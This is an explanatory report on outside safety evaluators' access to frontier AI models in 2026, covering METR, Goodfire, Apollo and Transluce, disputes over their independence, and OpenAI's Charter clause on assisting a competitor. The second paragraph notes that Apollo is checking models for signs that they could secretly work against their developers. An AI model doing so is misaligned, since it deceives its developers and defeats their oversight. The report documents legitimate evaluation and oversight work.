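In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic promised outside evaluators much closer access. Leaders of the major American developers had signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent audits. Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to its own risk team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The arrangement excludes user data, legal information and the models' architecture. The last exclusion suggests that METR cannot read the weights, because the shapes of the weight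 matrices would reveal much of the architecture.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in November. The evaluators can receive model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training, which almost certainly requires access to the models' activations. Apollo will study selected models, some of them unreleased, for signs that they could secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. It is unclear from OpenAI's description whether evaluators can copy the checkpoints or only run them on OpenAI's machines.

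| Form of access | Who has used or agreed to it | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| API with some filters relaxed | OpenAI and Anthropic, testing each other in 2025 | None |
| API with raw reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards | METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol | None reported beyond the reasoning text |
| Work inside the company | METR at Anthropic; Goodfire at OpenAI | Architecture excluded for METR; analysis during training for Goodfire |
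| Remote measurement tools | Academic researchers, on open-weight models | Activations and gradients |
| Secure enclave | OpenMined's pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute | Depends on the agreed program; the pilot used a small public model |
| Copy of a rival's proprietary weights, for testing | No publicly known case | Complete |

The new evaluators' independence is still in dispute. People who spoke to Reuters said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, while it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts only confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions. Redactions can hide important information, because the details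 a developer most wants to protect sometimes show how risky a model is.

Financial ties create a further conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Google DeepMind also pays its outside testers, while xAI did not name the ones it used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

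### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI made a promise that could involve much closer cooperation than testing. It wrote that a race to build AGI might leave too little time for safety, so if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Its example of when this might apply was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within the next two years.

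The clause does not mention weights, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could keep the promise by lending researchers, supplying computing power or sharing safety methods. Any transfer of weights would probably go from OpenAI to the other project, which would have less use for them because it would already be ahead. The clause does not require the leading project to give OpenAI anything.

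The clause would also be hard to enforce. The Charter is a public statement, not a contract with a competitor. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was trustworthy enough and close enough to AGI, and would have to accept that it was behind.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. In November 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI's board had approached Anthropic about a merger after dismissing Sam Altman. A merger would probably have given each company's researchers access to the other's weights, but the approach arose from OpenAI's leadership crisis, and nothing public connects it to the Charter. When Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to slow their progress, Altman agreed that they should pace themselves but said this did not mean stopping, according to La Tercera. A joint slowdown would leave each company with its own models, whereas the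 Charter describes OpenAI ceasing to compete and helping another developer finish its project.
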